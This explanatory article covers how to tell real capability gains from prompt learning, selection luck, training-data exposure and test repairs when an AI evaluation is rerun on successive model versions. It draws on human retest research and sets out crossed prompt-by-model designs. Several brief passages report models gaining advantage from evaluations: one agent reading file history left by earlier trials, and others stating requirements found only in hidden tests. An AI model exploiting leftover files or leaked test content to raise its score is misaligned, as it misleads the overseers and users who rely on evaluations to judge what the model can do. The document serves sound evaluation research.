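# Telling real capability gains from prompt learning when an AI evaluation is repeated across model versions

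## What can raise the score when an evaluation is repeated

An AI evaluation is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which developers and outside testers use to measure what a model can do. A public evaluation is often called a benchmark. Developers release language models in successive versions, such as GPT-4 and then GPT-5, and testers run the same evaluation on each version to find out how much it has improved on the last.

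A later model can score higher without being more capable. The testers may have learned to write better prompts. The model may have trained on the test questions or very similar ones, or someone may have corrected errors in the test. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a review of that line of models, lists cleaner benchmarks, better prompting, stronger tools and updated scoring among the factors that can make a later model look stronger even if it hasn't memorised any answers.

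### What testers run

An item is one task in an evaluation. For example, an item might ask, "A warehouse holds 240 boxes and ships 35 a day. After how many full days are fewer than 100 left?" The answer key lists 5, because exactly 100 boxes are left after four days, and a program marks a reply correct if it finds a 5 where it looks for the answer. The prompt is the text the tester sends with the item, such as "Answer the question" or half a page of advice about checking boundary cases.

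Longer tasks also need a scaffold (often called a harness), the program around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. A model that works through a task step by step in a scaffold is an agent. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating the model and the scaffold together.

*Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) describes a score as the output of a procedure whose inputs are the items, the prompt, the settings for choosing each next word, the scoring rule, the model and noise. Running "the same evaluation" again does not by itself keep any of these inputs constant.

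### Who adapts between two runs

Testers can adapt their prompts within an hour by reading the failed answers, changing the wording, running the items again and keeping whatever scored higher. *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2024) recorded this process in an experiment with 1,893 people, none of them expert prompt writers. In sessions of at most 25 minutes, each person had at least ten tries at describing a target picture so that an image generator would reproduce it. People with the newer generator, DALL-E 3, wrote prompts 24% longer than people with DALL-E 2, and the difference widened over the tries.

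A rise in score that comes from testers, or programs working for them, finding prompts and scaffolds that suit an evaluation is prompt learning. (Machine-learning papers also use the phrase for a training technique that adjusts a prompt's numerical representation and leaves the model's weights alone. That technique is not meant here.)

The scaffold can matter as much as the wording. Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessOpt-Bench*, put one model into five ready-made scaffolds on a set of command-line tasks, and its score ranged from 33% to 61%. On scientific problems, *DeltaScience* (2026) found that changing the scaffold around a fixed model added 11.0 points, while changing the model inside a fixed scaffold added 5.1 or 6.0. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), by contrast, found that the spread between models across its benchmarks was 5.2 times the spread between scaffolds.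 But that spread between models runs from the weakest to the strongest. Successive versions are usually much closer to each other, so a new scaffold can more easily outweigh the new model.

Searching for a good prompt can also raise the score by luck. If a tester tries thirty prompts on the same items and reports the best one, part of its lead is due to chance, which is called selection luck. Ursekar and colleagues had language models search for scaffolds. In 115 of 162 runs, the chosen scaffold's score on unseen items was lower than the best score observed during the search, although a difference between the two sets of items could also have contributed.

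Testers do not spread this effort evenly across models. In *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, Marie (2026) reviewed the score tables that four companies published with new models in one week. A new model may get a fresh run, a search over configurations and the newest scaffold, while its rivals appear with older numbers copied from elsewhere. Claude Opus 5 was listed at 75.4% on a computer-use test in two companies' tables and at 68.3% in a third's.

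A developer who wants a high score on warehouse questions can generate thousands of similar ones with the same answer format and train the next version on them, without using any real test items. This produces format familiarity, meaning that the model is prepared for that type of task and its answer format. Outsiders can see format familiarity only indirectly. *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3*, by the biology software company LatchBio, found that the model Kimi K3 kept referring to a "grader" even on tasks that had none. This is consistent with heavy training on graded tasks but does not prove it.

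Item exposure is more direct. The evaluation's own items, or close copies, are in the training data, so the model can recall answers instead of working them out. Exposure can differ sharply between neighbouring versions. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) used an automatic judge to count the command-line tasks, out of 63, in which a model stated requirements found only in the hidden tests while solving the task. The count was 9 for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 1 for Kimi K3.

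An agent can also keep information about a test in stored memory, without any training. Anthropic noticed Claude gaining an unfair advantage on some tasks by reading the file history left by earlier trials. In *PAST-Bench*, Xue, Ding and colleagues (2026) ran agents on matched tasks with and without access to their saved notes. One model, GLM-5.1, averaged 0.71 with the notes and 0.52 without them, on a scale from 0 to 1. But some agents in *No Reset* (2026) scored lower when they kept their state from task to task, and the agents carried forward unchecked assumptions as well as useful scripts. Testers comparing models can rule out these effects by starting every run with an empty memory and a clean set of files.

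A practice effect is any rise in score caused by earlier contact with a test rather than by a gain in the ability the test measures. Psychologists use the term for people who take the same test twice, and it also fits repeated AI evaluations.

The maintainers of an evaluation also change it, usually for good reasons. They fix wrong answer keys, reword ambiguous items and loosen scoring rules that reject valid answers. In one case from Anthropic's guide, Claude Opus 4.5's score on a test of reproducing published research rose from 42% to 95% after repairs to the test and a switch to a less restrictive scaffold, with no change to the model.

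### The change in score as a sum

Put together, these causes give a simple piece of bookkeeping:

change in score = capability gain + prompt learning + selection luck + item exposure + format familiarity + changes to the test + noise

Any term can be negative, and the sum assumes that the testers have cleared stored memory before each run.

| Term | How it arises | What takes it out of the comparison |
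|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The new version does this kind of task better | Nothing; it is what the comparison is for |
| Prompt learning | Testers find prompts and scaffolds that suit the evaluation | Equal prompt effort for both versions |
| Selection luck | Testers choose a prompt by its score on the same items | Scoring the chosen prompt on items that played no part in the choice |
| Item exposure | Items or close copies enter the training data | Items that neither version has met |
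| Format familiarity | The developer trains on similar tasks | Equal practice for both versions |
| Changes to the test | Maintainers repair items or scoring | Running both versions on one edition |
| Noise | Answers vary from run to run, and the items are a sample | More items and repeated runs, which shrink it |

Noise is substantial. On 400 items, a score near 60% has a standard error of about 2.5 points from item sampling alone.

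Most real comparisons contain several of these terms at once. *WorkBench Revisited* (Styles and Miller, 2026) returned to a test of office tasks on which the best agent of 2024, built on GPT-4, had completed 43%. The best agent of 2026, Claude Fable 5, completed 98%. Between those two results, Styles and Miller had corrected the test and replaced the scaffold with one that removed a whole class of formatting errors. To measure the effect of the corrections, they ran GPT-4 on both versions of the test, and it scored 49% on the original and 57% on the corrected one. That leaves about 41 points between the two models on the corrected test. Some of that gap may not reflect greater capability, because the tasks and answers had been on the public web since 2024. Styles and Miller call their results over time an upper bound on real progress.

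Some causes raise the score only in combination, so the sum is slightly too simple in giving each one a separate size. In Jahani and colleagues' picture experiment, moving from the old generator with its users' prompts to the new generator with its users' prompts raised the similarity score by 0.0164. Running the old prompts on the new generator gave 0.0084 of that, so the researchers credited about half the gain to the model and the rest to prompting. Running the new prompts on the old generator gained only 0.0020, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and leaves 0.0144 for the change of generator. Prompting's share is therefore 48% if the generator is changed first and 12% if the prompts are changed first. The order matters because a longer description helps only a generator that can follow it, and the analyst has to decide how to divide the credit for the combination.

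*MedicalHarness* (2026), which compares models and scaffolds on medical tasks, calculates this joint part separately but counts it in the scaffold's share. Adding it to the model's share would be just as sound arithmetically. A percentage "due to prompting" therefore means little unless its author states the order of the steps or which share includes the joint part.

A fault in the test can also raise the score if a newer version happens to behave in a way that avoids it. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* describes a newer model that had started adding limits to its database queries, which happened to avoid a defect in the scaffold. Much of the model's apparent improvement disappeared after an Anthropic engineer repaired the defect.

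### What counts as a capability gain

A capability gain is an improvement that also appears on new items of the same kind when both model versions get equal help from prompts and practice. Evaluators can test for a gain defined this way without settling what ability is.

New items deal with item exposure and selection luck. The definition also requires equal help and equal practice, because a prompt that suits warehouse questions, or training on their format, will help with new warehouse questions too. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) gives the reason for equal practice, which is that one model may outscore another because it has had more exposure to the type of task. The definition is limited to items "of the same kind" because a gain on warehouse arithmetic is no evidence of a gain on contract law.

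Two awkward cases put the definition under some strain.

**The new model may have learned to follow answer formats in general.** If it reliably puts its answer where scoring programs look, it will do so on new items too, which makes the habit look like a capability. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) measured how much this habit can add to a score. It compared models before and after reinforcement learning that rewarded answers a program could check, and scored the same stored outputs in two ways. On 500 school science questions, one model gained 30.6 points when the scoring program read only answers inside a special box markup, but 9.8 points when the program also accepted answers stated in the text. Across four before-and-after pairs of small models and three multiple-choice tests, the average gain fell from 22.5 points to 4.0 under the second method, so 82% of it was format. When the prompt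 asked for the box, format still accounted for 79% of the gain. But in a larger pair trained with a different recipe, almost none of the gain was format.

By the definition, the 82% is not a capability gain in answering science questions, because it disappears when the scoring treats both models' formats alike. It could be a capability gain on an evaluation of following format instructions, if the items used formats new to both versions. Something else may also have improved even when there is a format effect. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found that short training mostly taught formatting, while longer training added a modest real gain in reasoning.

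**The new model may need less careful prompting than its predecessor.** Suppose the two versions score the same when testers have tuned a prompt for each, but the new one scores higher on the bare question. Each comparison gives both versions equal help, so under the definition there is a capability gain without tuning and none with it. That seems right, because the new version benefits somebody who types plain questions but not a company with a carefully tuned prompt. The definition therefore requires that a reported gain include the level of help at which testers measured it.

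Giving two model versions the same prompt also doesn't mean giving them equal help. In *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore*, Khan (2025) wrote a strict prompt for school mathematics problems that forbade the use of outside common sense. GPT-4o scored 97% with it and 93% with a simple request to think step by step, while GPT-5 scored 94.0% and 96.4%. GPT-5 therefore looks about three points worse than GPT-4o with the strict prompt but about three points better with the simple one. GPT-4o was tested on only 100 problems, so its four-point difference amounts to four problems, but GPT-5's lower score with the strict prompt was measured on 1,317.

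Newer versions do not always do better with simpler prompts. *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions* (Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig, 2026) tested three pairs of older models on 218 programming tasks. Elaborate prompts helped the newer GPT model less, or even hurt it, but they still helped the newer Qwen model substantially. Sometimes the old prompt is fine. In *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026), a study of replacing one company's model with another's, prompts adapted to the new model were not clearly better than the original.

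A model's average score can rise because it has more knowledge or because its answers depend less on wording, and the average alone may not show which. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) examined 119 changes of model, reasoning mode or prompt, and found that equal changes in accuracy could come with very different changes in how reliably a model answered the same question across wordings.

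### An invented gain of 14 points

The team, the models and the scores in this example are invented. In spring, a team runs version A with prompt P1 on an evaluation of 400 public items, including the warehouse question. Version A scores 60%, or 240 items. In autumn, the team runs version B with a new prompt, P2. Version B scores 74%, or 296 items.

The team reports a gain of 14 points, but it changed both the model version and the prompt between the two runs. The test items were also public during that time, so the developer of version B could have seen them.

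## What repeated testing of people has shown about practice effects

Research on people who retake tests goes back nearly a century, largely because employers, universities and clinics often test the same person more than once. Psychologists call a rise in score from one sitting to the next a retest gain, whatever its cause. They measure it in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's scores vary. On an IQ scale, one standard deviation is 15 points.

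### How large the gains are

In *Retesting in selection* (2007), Hausknecht, Halpert and colleagues pooled 50 studies of cognitive ability tests with 134,436 participants. The average gain was 0.26 standard deviations, or about 4 IQ points. It was larger when people had coaching and when the second test was identical to the first. In *If At First You Don't Succeed, Try, Try Again*, Schleicher, Van Iddekinge and colleagues translate these results into ranks. An applicant at the 50th percentile on the first test would reach the 60th on the second and the 71st on the third.

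The gains eventually level off. *Retest effects in cognitive ability tests* (Scharfen, Peters and Holling, 2018) covered 122 studies and 153,185 people over up to four sittings, and found no further gain after the third. Gains level off later on tests of working memory, which require people to hold information in mind while using it. In *Retest effects in working memory capacity tests* (Scharfen, Jansen and Holling, 2018), scores were higher than at the first sitting by 0.28 standard deviations at the second, 0.51 at the third and 0.81 at the fourth. The last figure is less certain because only 16 samples had a fourth sitting, while 95 had a second.

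Practice effects on individual tests can be far from the average. In *Investigating retest effects in cognitive ability tests*, Pallentin, Rummel and Danner (2026) tested 203 people in three sessions and found that scores rose by about 10 IQ points each time. Memory tasks showed the largest gains and creativity tasks the smallest.

An alternate form is a second test with different items, written to the same plan and meant to be equally hard. Using one removes less than half of the practice gain, which suggests that remembering the items is not the only reason people improve. *Automatic- and Transformer-Based Automatic Item Generation* (Sommer and Arendasy, 2025) reports average gains of 0.37 to 0.42 standard deviations on identical forms and 0.22 to 0.23 on alternate ones. When the new items differ only on the surface, as when the warehouse question asks about crates instead of boxes, the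 gain is often almost as large as on an identical test. This may be why alternate forms made so little difference in the working-memory studies, where the gain was 0.30 with them and 0.32 without. Many of those forms probably used the same digits or letters in a new order.

### Why scores rise on a second sitting

Lievens, Reeve and Heggestad (2007), in *An examination of psychometric bias due to retesting on cognitive ability tests*, sorted the possible causes into three groups, which most later work has kept:

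- The person's ability has really grown.
- Something that held the person back at first, such as nerves or confusion about the rules, has gone.
- The person remembers items or has learned tricks that work on this test, such as ruling out implausible options.

Jendryczko, Scharfen and Holling (2019), in *The Impact of Situational Test Anxiety on Retest Effects*, explain that the accuracy of a retest score depends on why it rose. If the person's ability has grown, the test measures it as well as before. The second score is more accurate than the first if the person has become less anxious, but less accurate if they have learned tricks for taking the test.

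Growth in ability is the least likely of these explanations. In *Implications of Short-Term Retest Effects for the Interpretation of Longitudinal Change*, Salthouse and Tucker-Drob (2008) retested adults after about a week on average, too soon for their abilities to have developed much in the ordinary way, and still found gains on most tests. Sommer and Arendasy's review found that retest gains don't seem to spread to the broader abilities the tests are meant to reflect, which suggests that taking the test doesn't train those abilities either.

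Remembering items explains part of the gain on some tests. Salthouse and Tucker-Drob gave 227 people the same items twice and 205 people different items the second time. Identical items generally produced larger gains on reasoning and memory tests, but made little difference on most tests of speed and spatial skill. People who see an item twice may still not know its answer. Zhou and Cao (2020), in *Does Retest Effect Impact Test Performance of Repeaters in Different Subgroups?*, studied people retaking a professional licensing test. Those who got the same form again tended to gain more than those who got a new one, yet over a third of the responses on the repeated form were wrong both times.

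Falling anxiety seems to improve scores mainly at the start. Jendryczko and colleagues gave people a pattern-completion test seven times and estimated how much anxiety lowered their scores each time. They found this effect only in the first two sittings, and it shrank most at the second, when scores rose most. Scores kept rising until the fourth sitting, so falling anxiety can't explain all of the improvement.

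Much of the remaining gain probably comes from learning how to tackle the items. In *Reducing the effect size of the retest effect*, Arendasy and Sommer (2017) randomly assigned 960 people to five combinations of test forms, taken a month apart. The results fitted a model of learning during the test. The gain was much smaller when the first test was adaptive, meaning that a program chose each item to match the person's level. People usually get about half the items right on such a test. The proposed reason for the smaller gain is that an adaptive test has few easy items, which leave people spare attention to notice which approach works.

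The evidence on what retest scores measure is mixed. Lievens and colleagues studied 941 candidates and found that retest scores reflected general ability less and memory more than first scores did. But Van Iddekinge and Arnold, reviewing the research in *Retaking Employment Tests*, found that retest scores tend to be more reliable than first scores and to predict academic and job performance somewhat better. They conclude that research has not yet clearly separated the causes. Even when the second score is the better measure, the change between sittings overstates growth because the first score was too low.

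### Score inflation in schools

Training between tests adds to the gain in scores. *Computer-Based Training and Repeated Test Performance* (Hermes, Maier and colleagues) cites an experiment in which students who trained online every day between two pattern tests gained 0.97 standard deviations, while students who did not train gained 0.49. Teachers provide similar training in schools, and they provide more of it when officials judge the school by its results. Score inflation is a rise in test results that exceeds the rise in pupils' knowledge of the subject. Researchers look for it with an audit test, a second test of the same subject that nobody has prepared the pupils for.

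*The Effects of High-Stakes Testing on Achievement* (Koretz, Linn, Dunbar and Shepard, 1991) describes a large school district that put pressure on its schools to raise scores. The district used one commercial test until 1986 and switched to another in 1987. Average third-grade mathematics scores fell by about half a school year but had returned to the old level by 1990. The researchers then gave the old test to a random sample of third-grade classes, and the pupils scored about half a school year lower on it than on the new one.

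Each time, pupils did worse on the test their teachers were not preparing them for. The new test can't simply have been harder, because by 1990 pupils scored higher on it than on the old one. Lack of effort is also a poor explanation, because the 1987 drop was on the district's official test, not on a researcher's test that didn't count and that pupils might not try hard on. The reading results were less consistent than the mathematics results.

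The third-graders of 1990 were also different children from those of 1987. They had not taken the test in earlier years, so remembering it could not have raised their scores. Their teachers had become familiar with the test and passed on the benefit through what they taught.

In 1992 Kentucky introduced a statewide test with cash rewards for schools that improved and sanctions for those that declined. In *The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System*, Koretz and Barron (1998) compared its results with Kentucky's scores on the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a federal test given to samples of pupils with no consequences for their schools.

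| Subject and grade | Years | Gain on the state test | Gain on the national test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, grade 4 | 1992–1994 | 0.76 | −0.03 |
| Mathematics, grade 4 | 1992–1996 | 0.61 | 0.17 |
| Mathematics, grade 8 | 1992–1996 | 0.52 | 0.13 |

The gains are in standard deviations. In mathematics, the state test showed about four times as much progress as the national one, and in reading the national test showed none. Some of the difference may be real learning rather than inflation, if teachers taught topics well that only the state test covered. But the two tests overlapped a good deal, and a gap this large is hard to explain by coverage alone.

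### Three designs for separating practice from growth

The simplest design uses alternate forms, which are two versions of a test written to the same plan. Researchers randomly assign which form people take first, so that any difference in difficulty cancels out. Another group takes the same form twice. If that group gains more than the others, the extra gain is due to the particular items. Both gains include whatever people have learned about the type of task. *Brief International Cognitive Assessment for MS (BICAMS)*, a set of standards for testing people with multiple sclerosis, gives the example of somebody who learns to give names to abstract figures and can do so again with new figures.

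Alternate forms fail when they differ too little, as with the crates, or when they differ in difficulty. *Brief International Cognitive Assessment for MS (BICAMS)* also describes a symbol-matching test for which there was little evidence that the early alternate forms were equivalent. If everyone takes the harder form second, its added difficulty hides part of the practice effect.

Another design adds a group tested only once. Suppose a group averages 60 in spring and 68 in autumn. A second group, chosen at random from the same population, takes the test for the first time in autumn and averages 64. Both groups lived through the same months, so the 4-point difference between them in autumn is the effect of having taken the test before. The other 4 points of the first group's gain come from growth or anything else that happened to everybody between the two tests.

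This comparison overstates the practice effect if weaker people drop out before the second sitting, because those who remain were stronger to begin with. If the newcomers already know the items, their scores rise too, and the practice effect looks smaller than it is. Sommer and Arendasy describe test-takers who memorise items and share them with people who will sit the test later.

The psychologist Richard Solomon proposed a fuller design in 1949, for experiments in which a first test might change how people respond to a treatment. Researchers randomly assign people to four groups. Here the treatment is a course, and the scores are invented:

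| Group | First test | Course | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | 70 |
| 2 | Yes | No | 63 |
| 3 | No | Yes | 64 |
| 4 | No | No | 60 |

Without a first test, the course adds 4 points (64 minus 60). Without the course, the first test adds 3 (63 minus 60). Together they add 10, so 3 points appear only when a person has had both. Perhaps the first test showed people what to listen for in the course. An experimenter who ran only groups 1 and 2 would report that the course adds 7 points, but it adds only 4 for people who take it without a test beforehand.

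The Solomon design needs many people, because the joint part depends on four averages and each has its own error. With 100 people in each group and a standard deviation of 15 points, the effect of the course within one pair of groups has a standard error of 2.1 points. The joint part has a standard error of 3.0 points, so the 3 points in the example could easily be chance. The design also doesn't show whether the first test helped through its items or its format. Finding that out would require giving some people an alternate form.

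### What carries over to models

A model with fixed weights and no stored memory retains nothing from an earlier test. If testers run version A again with the same prompt and settings, only noise should change its score. A rise larger than noise would explain means something else has changed. Files from the first run may still be in the scaffold, or the provider may have altered the model without changing its name.

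Practice therefore happens between versions, so a new version is more like a school's new class of third-graders than a person retaking a test. It has never taken the test, but the developer who chose its training data and the testers who write its prompts may know the test well.

The sizes of the human effects do not carry over to models. A gain of 0.26 standard deviations describes a shift within a population of people, and there is no sound way to convert it into points to subtract from a model's score. People also forget, and Scharfen and colleagues estimated that the gain on working-memory tests would be gone after about 64 weeks. But a public test item has more chances to enter training data the longer it stays online. The training data may also include the item's answer, which people retaking an exam often never learn.

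Of the three designs, alternate forms transfer best to models, and evaluators use rewritten items in much the same way. The human results suggest that rewriting must change more than the surface of an item. An equivalent of the group tested only once is harder to find. Every version with an empty memory is taking the test for the first time, so the useful comparison would be with a version trained without the test items or anything like them, which usually only the developer could make. Solomon's design requires the same control over training if the "first test" is exposure to the items, but testers can use its layout for things they control, such as which prompt each version gets.

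In the invented example, the team checks that every run began with an empty memory, so none of the 14 points can come from version B remembering the spring run. But the team remembered that run when it wrote P2, and some of the points could still come from version B's training data.

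## Separating better prompts from a better model by crossing the two

The team in the invented example changed the model and the prompt together, so nobody can tell from its two scores how much each change contributed. It also needs version A's score with the new prompt and version B's score with the old one. The team can get both by replay, which means running the prompts written for one version on another. Experimenters call testing all four combinations "crossing" the two factors, and Solomon's four groups have the same layout.

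### Filling the four cells

The work begins at the first run, before anyone knows what the next model will be like.

1. Save the whole first run: the exact prompt with any worked examples, the scaffold's code, the settings, the dated name of the model and every answer it gave.
2. When the new version arrives, write the new prompt and record how many hours and attempts it took.
3. Run all four combinations within a few days of each other, on one edition of the test, with empty memories and the same settings. Repeat the old combination too, instead of copying its score from the first run.
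4. Count the crashed, cut-off and unreadable runs in each cell.
5. Score all four sets of answers with the same program.

Repeating the old combination catches changes that nobody recorded. If version A with the old prompt no longer scores close to 60%, the team should find out why before going further. The provider may have changed the model without changing its name. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites researchers who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. Small differences are normal, however. The same paper cites two earlier models that disagreed with themselves 2.8% and 7.0% of the time when asked the same thing again.

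Crashes can distort one cell more than another. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) crossed three scaffolds with five models on general-assistant tasks. On the harder tasks, the gap between Claude Opus 4.7's best and worst scaffolds was 14 points when crashed runs counted as wrong, but 28 points when Starace left out the runs hit by a software fault, which had mostly affected the two better scaffolds.

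The team in the example repeats its spring run, gets 60% again, and fills the other cells:

| | Old prompt (P1) | New prompt (P2) | Gain from the new prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 60 | 63 | 3 |
| Version B | 66 | 74 | 8 |
| Gain from the new version | 6 | 11 | |

### Dividing the 14 points

Jahani and colleagues, whose picture experiment is the main test of this design, define two effects that add up to the whole gain:

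model effect = new model with old prompts − old model with old prompts = 66 − 60 = 6

prompting effect = new model with new prompts − new model with old prompts = 74 − 66 = 8

These formulas change the model first and the prompt second. A team could just as well change the prompt first. Then the prompt adds 3 points (63 − 60) and the model adds 11 (74 − 63). The two answers differ because 5 of the 14 points appear only when the new prompt meets the new model:

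joint part = 74 − 66 − 63 + 60 = 5

With the model first, all 5 joint points go to the prompt. With the prompt first, they all go to the model. Averaging the two orders gives each side half:

model's share = (6 + 11) / 2 = 8.5

prompt's share = (8 + 3) / 2 = 5.5

This average is the two-factor case of the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint profit among partners. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) uses it to divide a rise in score between better formatting and better content. The rule treats both factors alike, and the shares always add up to the full gain. But the equal split is a convention, and a reader who sees all four cells can choose another.

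Each order is also useful for a different practical question. To estimate what it will gain by switching models, a company that is keeping its old prompts should use the 6, and one that has already adopted P2 should use the 11.

The joint part is the least certain estimate because it combines the noise of all four cells. If the cells were independent samples of 400 items, its standard error would be 4.7 points, so the 5-point joint part could be due to chance. The averaged model share of 8.5 would have a standard error of 2.4. The real errors are probably smaller, because all four cells use the same items and an unusually hard item lowers every score. The score of 74 may also be partly luck if the team chose P2 because it scored well on these items.

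Another weakness is that P1 and P2 are only two of the many prompts the team might have written, and adding items does not fix this. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analysed results from 22 agent benchmarks and estimated how far two scaffolds would agree in ranking the same models. The estimates ranged from 0.15 to 0.85 depending on the benchmark, where 1 is perfect agreement. Even unlimited similar tasks would have raised the reliability of the model rankings by at most about 0.10, because most of the remaining uncertainty came from having so few scaffolds. A team with money for more runs may therefore learn more from adding a second old prompt and a second new one than from adding another 400 items.

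### The picture experiment and its sequel

In December 2023, Jahani and colleagues randomly assigned participants to DALL-E 2, DALL-E 3, or DALL-E 3 with automatic prompt rewriting, without telling them which one they had. Each person was paid $4 to work on one of 15 target images, plus another $8 if their best image was among the top fifth. The generator kept no memory between attempts. The analysis covers 18,560 prompts.

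The researchers generated ten images from each prompt and averaged their similarity to the target, measured with CLIP, a model that converts images into lists of numbers for comparison. They did the replay some weeks later and regenerated the original combinations at the same time, in case the models had changed.

The gain from DALL-E 3 was about 0.19 standard deviations, and the researchers' main estimate is that 51% of it came from the model and 49% from better prompts. The prompting effect is less certain (p = 0.024, versus p < 0.00000001 for the model effect) because it is estimated by comparing prompts from different people, who vary a great deal. The model effect is estimated by running identical prompts on two generators.

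The new prompts barely improved the old generator's results, so most of the prompting effect depends on using them with the new model. Averaging over the two orders, model first and prompts first, attributes about 70% of the gain to the model and 30% to the prompts. The published 51/49 split shows what users would lose by upgrading without changing their prompts, but it is a poor summary of how much better DALL-E 3 is.

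Automatic prompt rewriting erased 58% of the gain (95% interval, 40% to 76%). By default, GPT-4 reworded each prompt before it reached DALL-E 3, often adding details that the target image did not contain. The researchers used a hidden instruction to suppress this in the main DALL-E 3 group, though some rewriting still got through. Anyone replaying saved prompts needs to check whether the provider rewrites them before they reach the model.

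The later journal version, with 3,750 people in all, adds an open-ended task. In the summer of 2025, 1,857 people designed logos for imaginary organisations, such as a brewery that wanted a pine tree, hops and barley. A language model compared pairs of logos, and the researchers converted its judgments into a quality score. Jahani and colleagues attributed 93% of the gain to the better model and 7% to prompting, and the prompting effect was not statistically distinguishable from zero. These results depend on the language model's judgments of quality. The researchers had also tried human raters, but they often disagreed too much to provide a stable standard.

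People also wrote longer prompts for DALL-E 3 in the logo task, but the extra words mattered much more when there was a target to match. The length of a new prompt, or the work that went into it, doesn't show how much it added to the score. Most AI evaluations have an answer key or a program that checks the result, so they are closer to the picture task than to the logo task.

### Results with language models

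Both DALL-E models are old, and an image generator may respond to prompts differently from a language model. People also seem to adapt their prompts to new language models. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) compared the chat logs of 246 people before and after they moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, and found a clear change in how they worded their requests, though this does not establish that the answers improved.

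Researchers have tested how swapping prompts affects scores mainly by using a program to tune a prompt for one model and then running that prompt on others. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) did this with chess puzzles. Of 49 pairings between a prompt and a model it was not tuned for, 31 raised the score, 16 lowered it and two left it unchanged. The prompt that helped its own model most lowered the scores of five other models, while another prompt raised the scores of all seven other models. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) swapped prompts among 11 models on a test of logical inference and found an average loss of 1.4%. For a given pair of models, the effect also depended on which model's prompt was moved to the other.

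Results on forecasting questions were similarly mixed. Wilson, an engineer at the forecasting site Metaculus, took the two best prompts tuned for GPT-4.1 and ran them on four other models. Both did better than the ordinary prompt on GPT-4.1-nano and o4-mini but worse on DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4. Some of these differences were probably noise.

In the picture experiment, the old model gained almost nothing from the new prompts, but this does not hold in general. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), language models built scaffolds for the weaker GPT-5.4-mini. A scaffold that GPT-5.4-mini built for itself raised its score by 0.17 to 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, and on one platform, scaffolds built by stronger models raised it by 0.31. If testers introduced such a scaffold along with a new model and gave it only to that model, they would credit the model with a gain that its predecessor could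 have shared. Teams can rule this out only by also testing the old model with the new prompt, which is the combination they are most tempted to skip because nobody plans to use it.

Newer models do not reliably depend less on their scaffolds either. On the harder tasks, Opus 4.7 gained more from a structured scaffold than the other Anthropic models did, contrary to Starace's prediction before the experiment that stronger models would be less sensitive. GPT-5.5's scores on those tasks differed by only 6 points across scaffolds. The basic scaffold had somewhat different tools from the other two, which may explain part of these gaps.

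### One frozen prompt or a prompt for each version

A team that repeats an evaluation every year needs a consistent policy on prompts. It can use the same prompt for every model version, or tune a prompt for each version with equal effort.

Keeping the prompt frozen takes little effort and leaves testers no room to favour the new model. Large gains can still show up this way. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent systems, reports that with mini-SWE-agent, a simple scaffold for repairing software, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 52.8% of the tasks and Claude Opus 4.5 solved 76.8%.

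But whoever wrote the frozen prompt was working with a particular model. Tursio had adjusted the prompts in its database search product until GPT-4-32k passed all of the company's tests. *Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025) reports that with the same prompts, GPT-4.1 passed 98% and GPT-4.5-preview 97.3%. New prompts with more explicit rules raised GPT-4.1 to 100%. The original comparison could hardly have favoured the newer models, because Tursio had adjusted the prompts to give the old one a perfect score.

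Freezing the scaffold can also favour the newer model. *DCAS* (2026) found that every fine-tuned coding model it examined did worse on at least one scaffold it had not trained with. If version B's developer trained it in the frozen scaffold, B has an advantage that would shrink in any other scaffold.

Tuning the prompt for each version can change the result considerably. In *Optimization before Evaluation*, Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues (2025) ranked five models on eight datasets with a standard prompt, then ranked them again after a program had tuned the instructions for each model. Agreement between the two rankings, on a scale from 1 (same order) through 0 (no relation) to −1 (reverse order), averaged 0.23 and ranged from −0.40 to 0.95. On school mathematics problems, a small open model with 8 billion parameters moved into first place after tuning.

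That average probably exaggerates the instability. With five models, each pair that changes places lowers the figure by 0.2, even if the two models were nearly tied. Sadjoli and colleagues also tuned each prompt only once, so they couldn't tell how much rerunning the tuning alone would have changed the rankings.

*Structured Prompting Enables More Robust Evaluation of Language Models* (Gaus, Aali and colleagues, 2025) kept the test items out of the tuning and found smaller but still important changes. The leading models changed places on three of seven benchmarks. On a test of medical calculations, o3 Mini led Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 34% to 21% with the standard prompt. With the best prompt for each model, the two were nearly tied, with o3 Mini at 34.7% and Claude at 35.3%.

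Much of that improvement came from simply asking for step-by-step reasoning. Averaged over the seven benchmarks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 64.8% with the standard prompt, 69.4% when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, and 69.8% with the most elaborate method. Putting the same modest effort into prompting every model may remove most of the unfairness of a fixed prompt.

Equal effort has to be something a reader can check, such as the same starting prompt, the same number of attempts, the same people or tuning program, and a stopping rule set in advance. Spending two days on a prompt for the old version and two weeks on one for the new version is not equal effort, even if each version ends up with its own prompt. In the invented example, the 63 and the 74 both come from a prompt that the team wrote for version B. To compare the versions at their best, the team would have to spend as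 long on a new prompt for version A as it spent on the one for version B. Version A might then score above 63.

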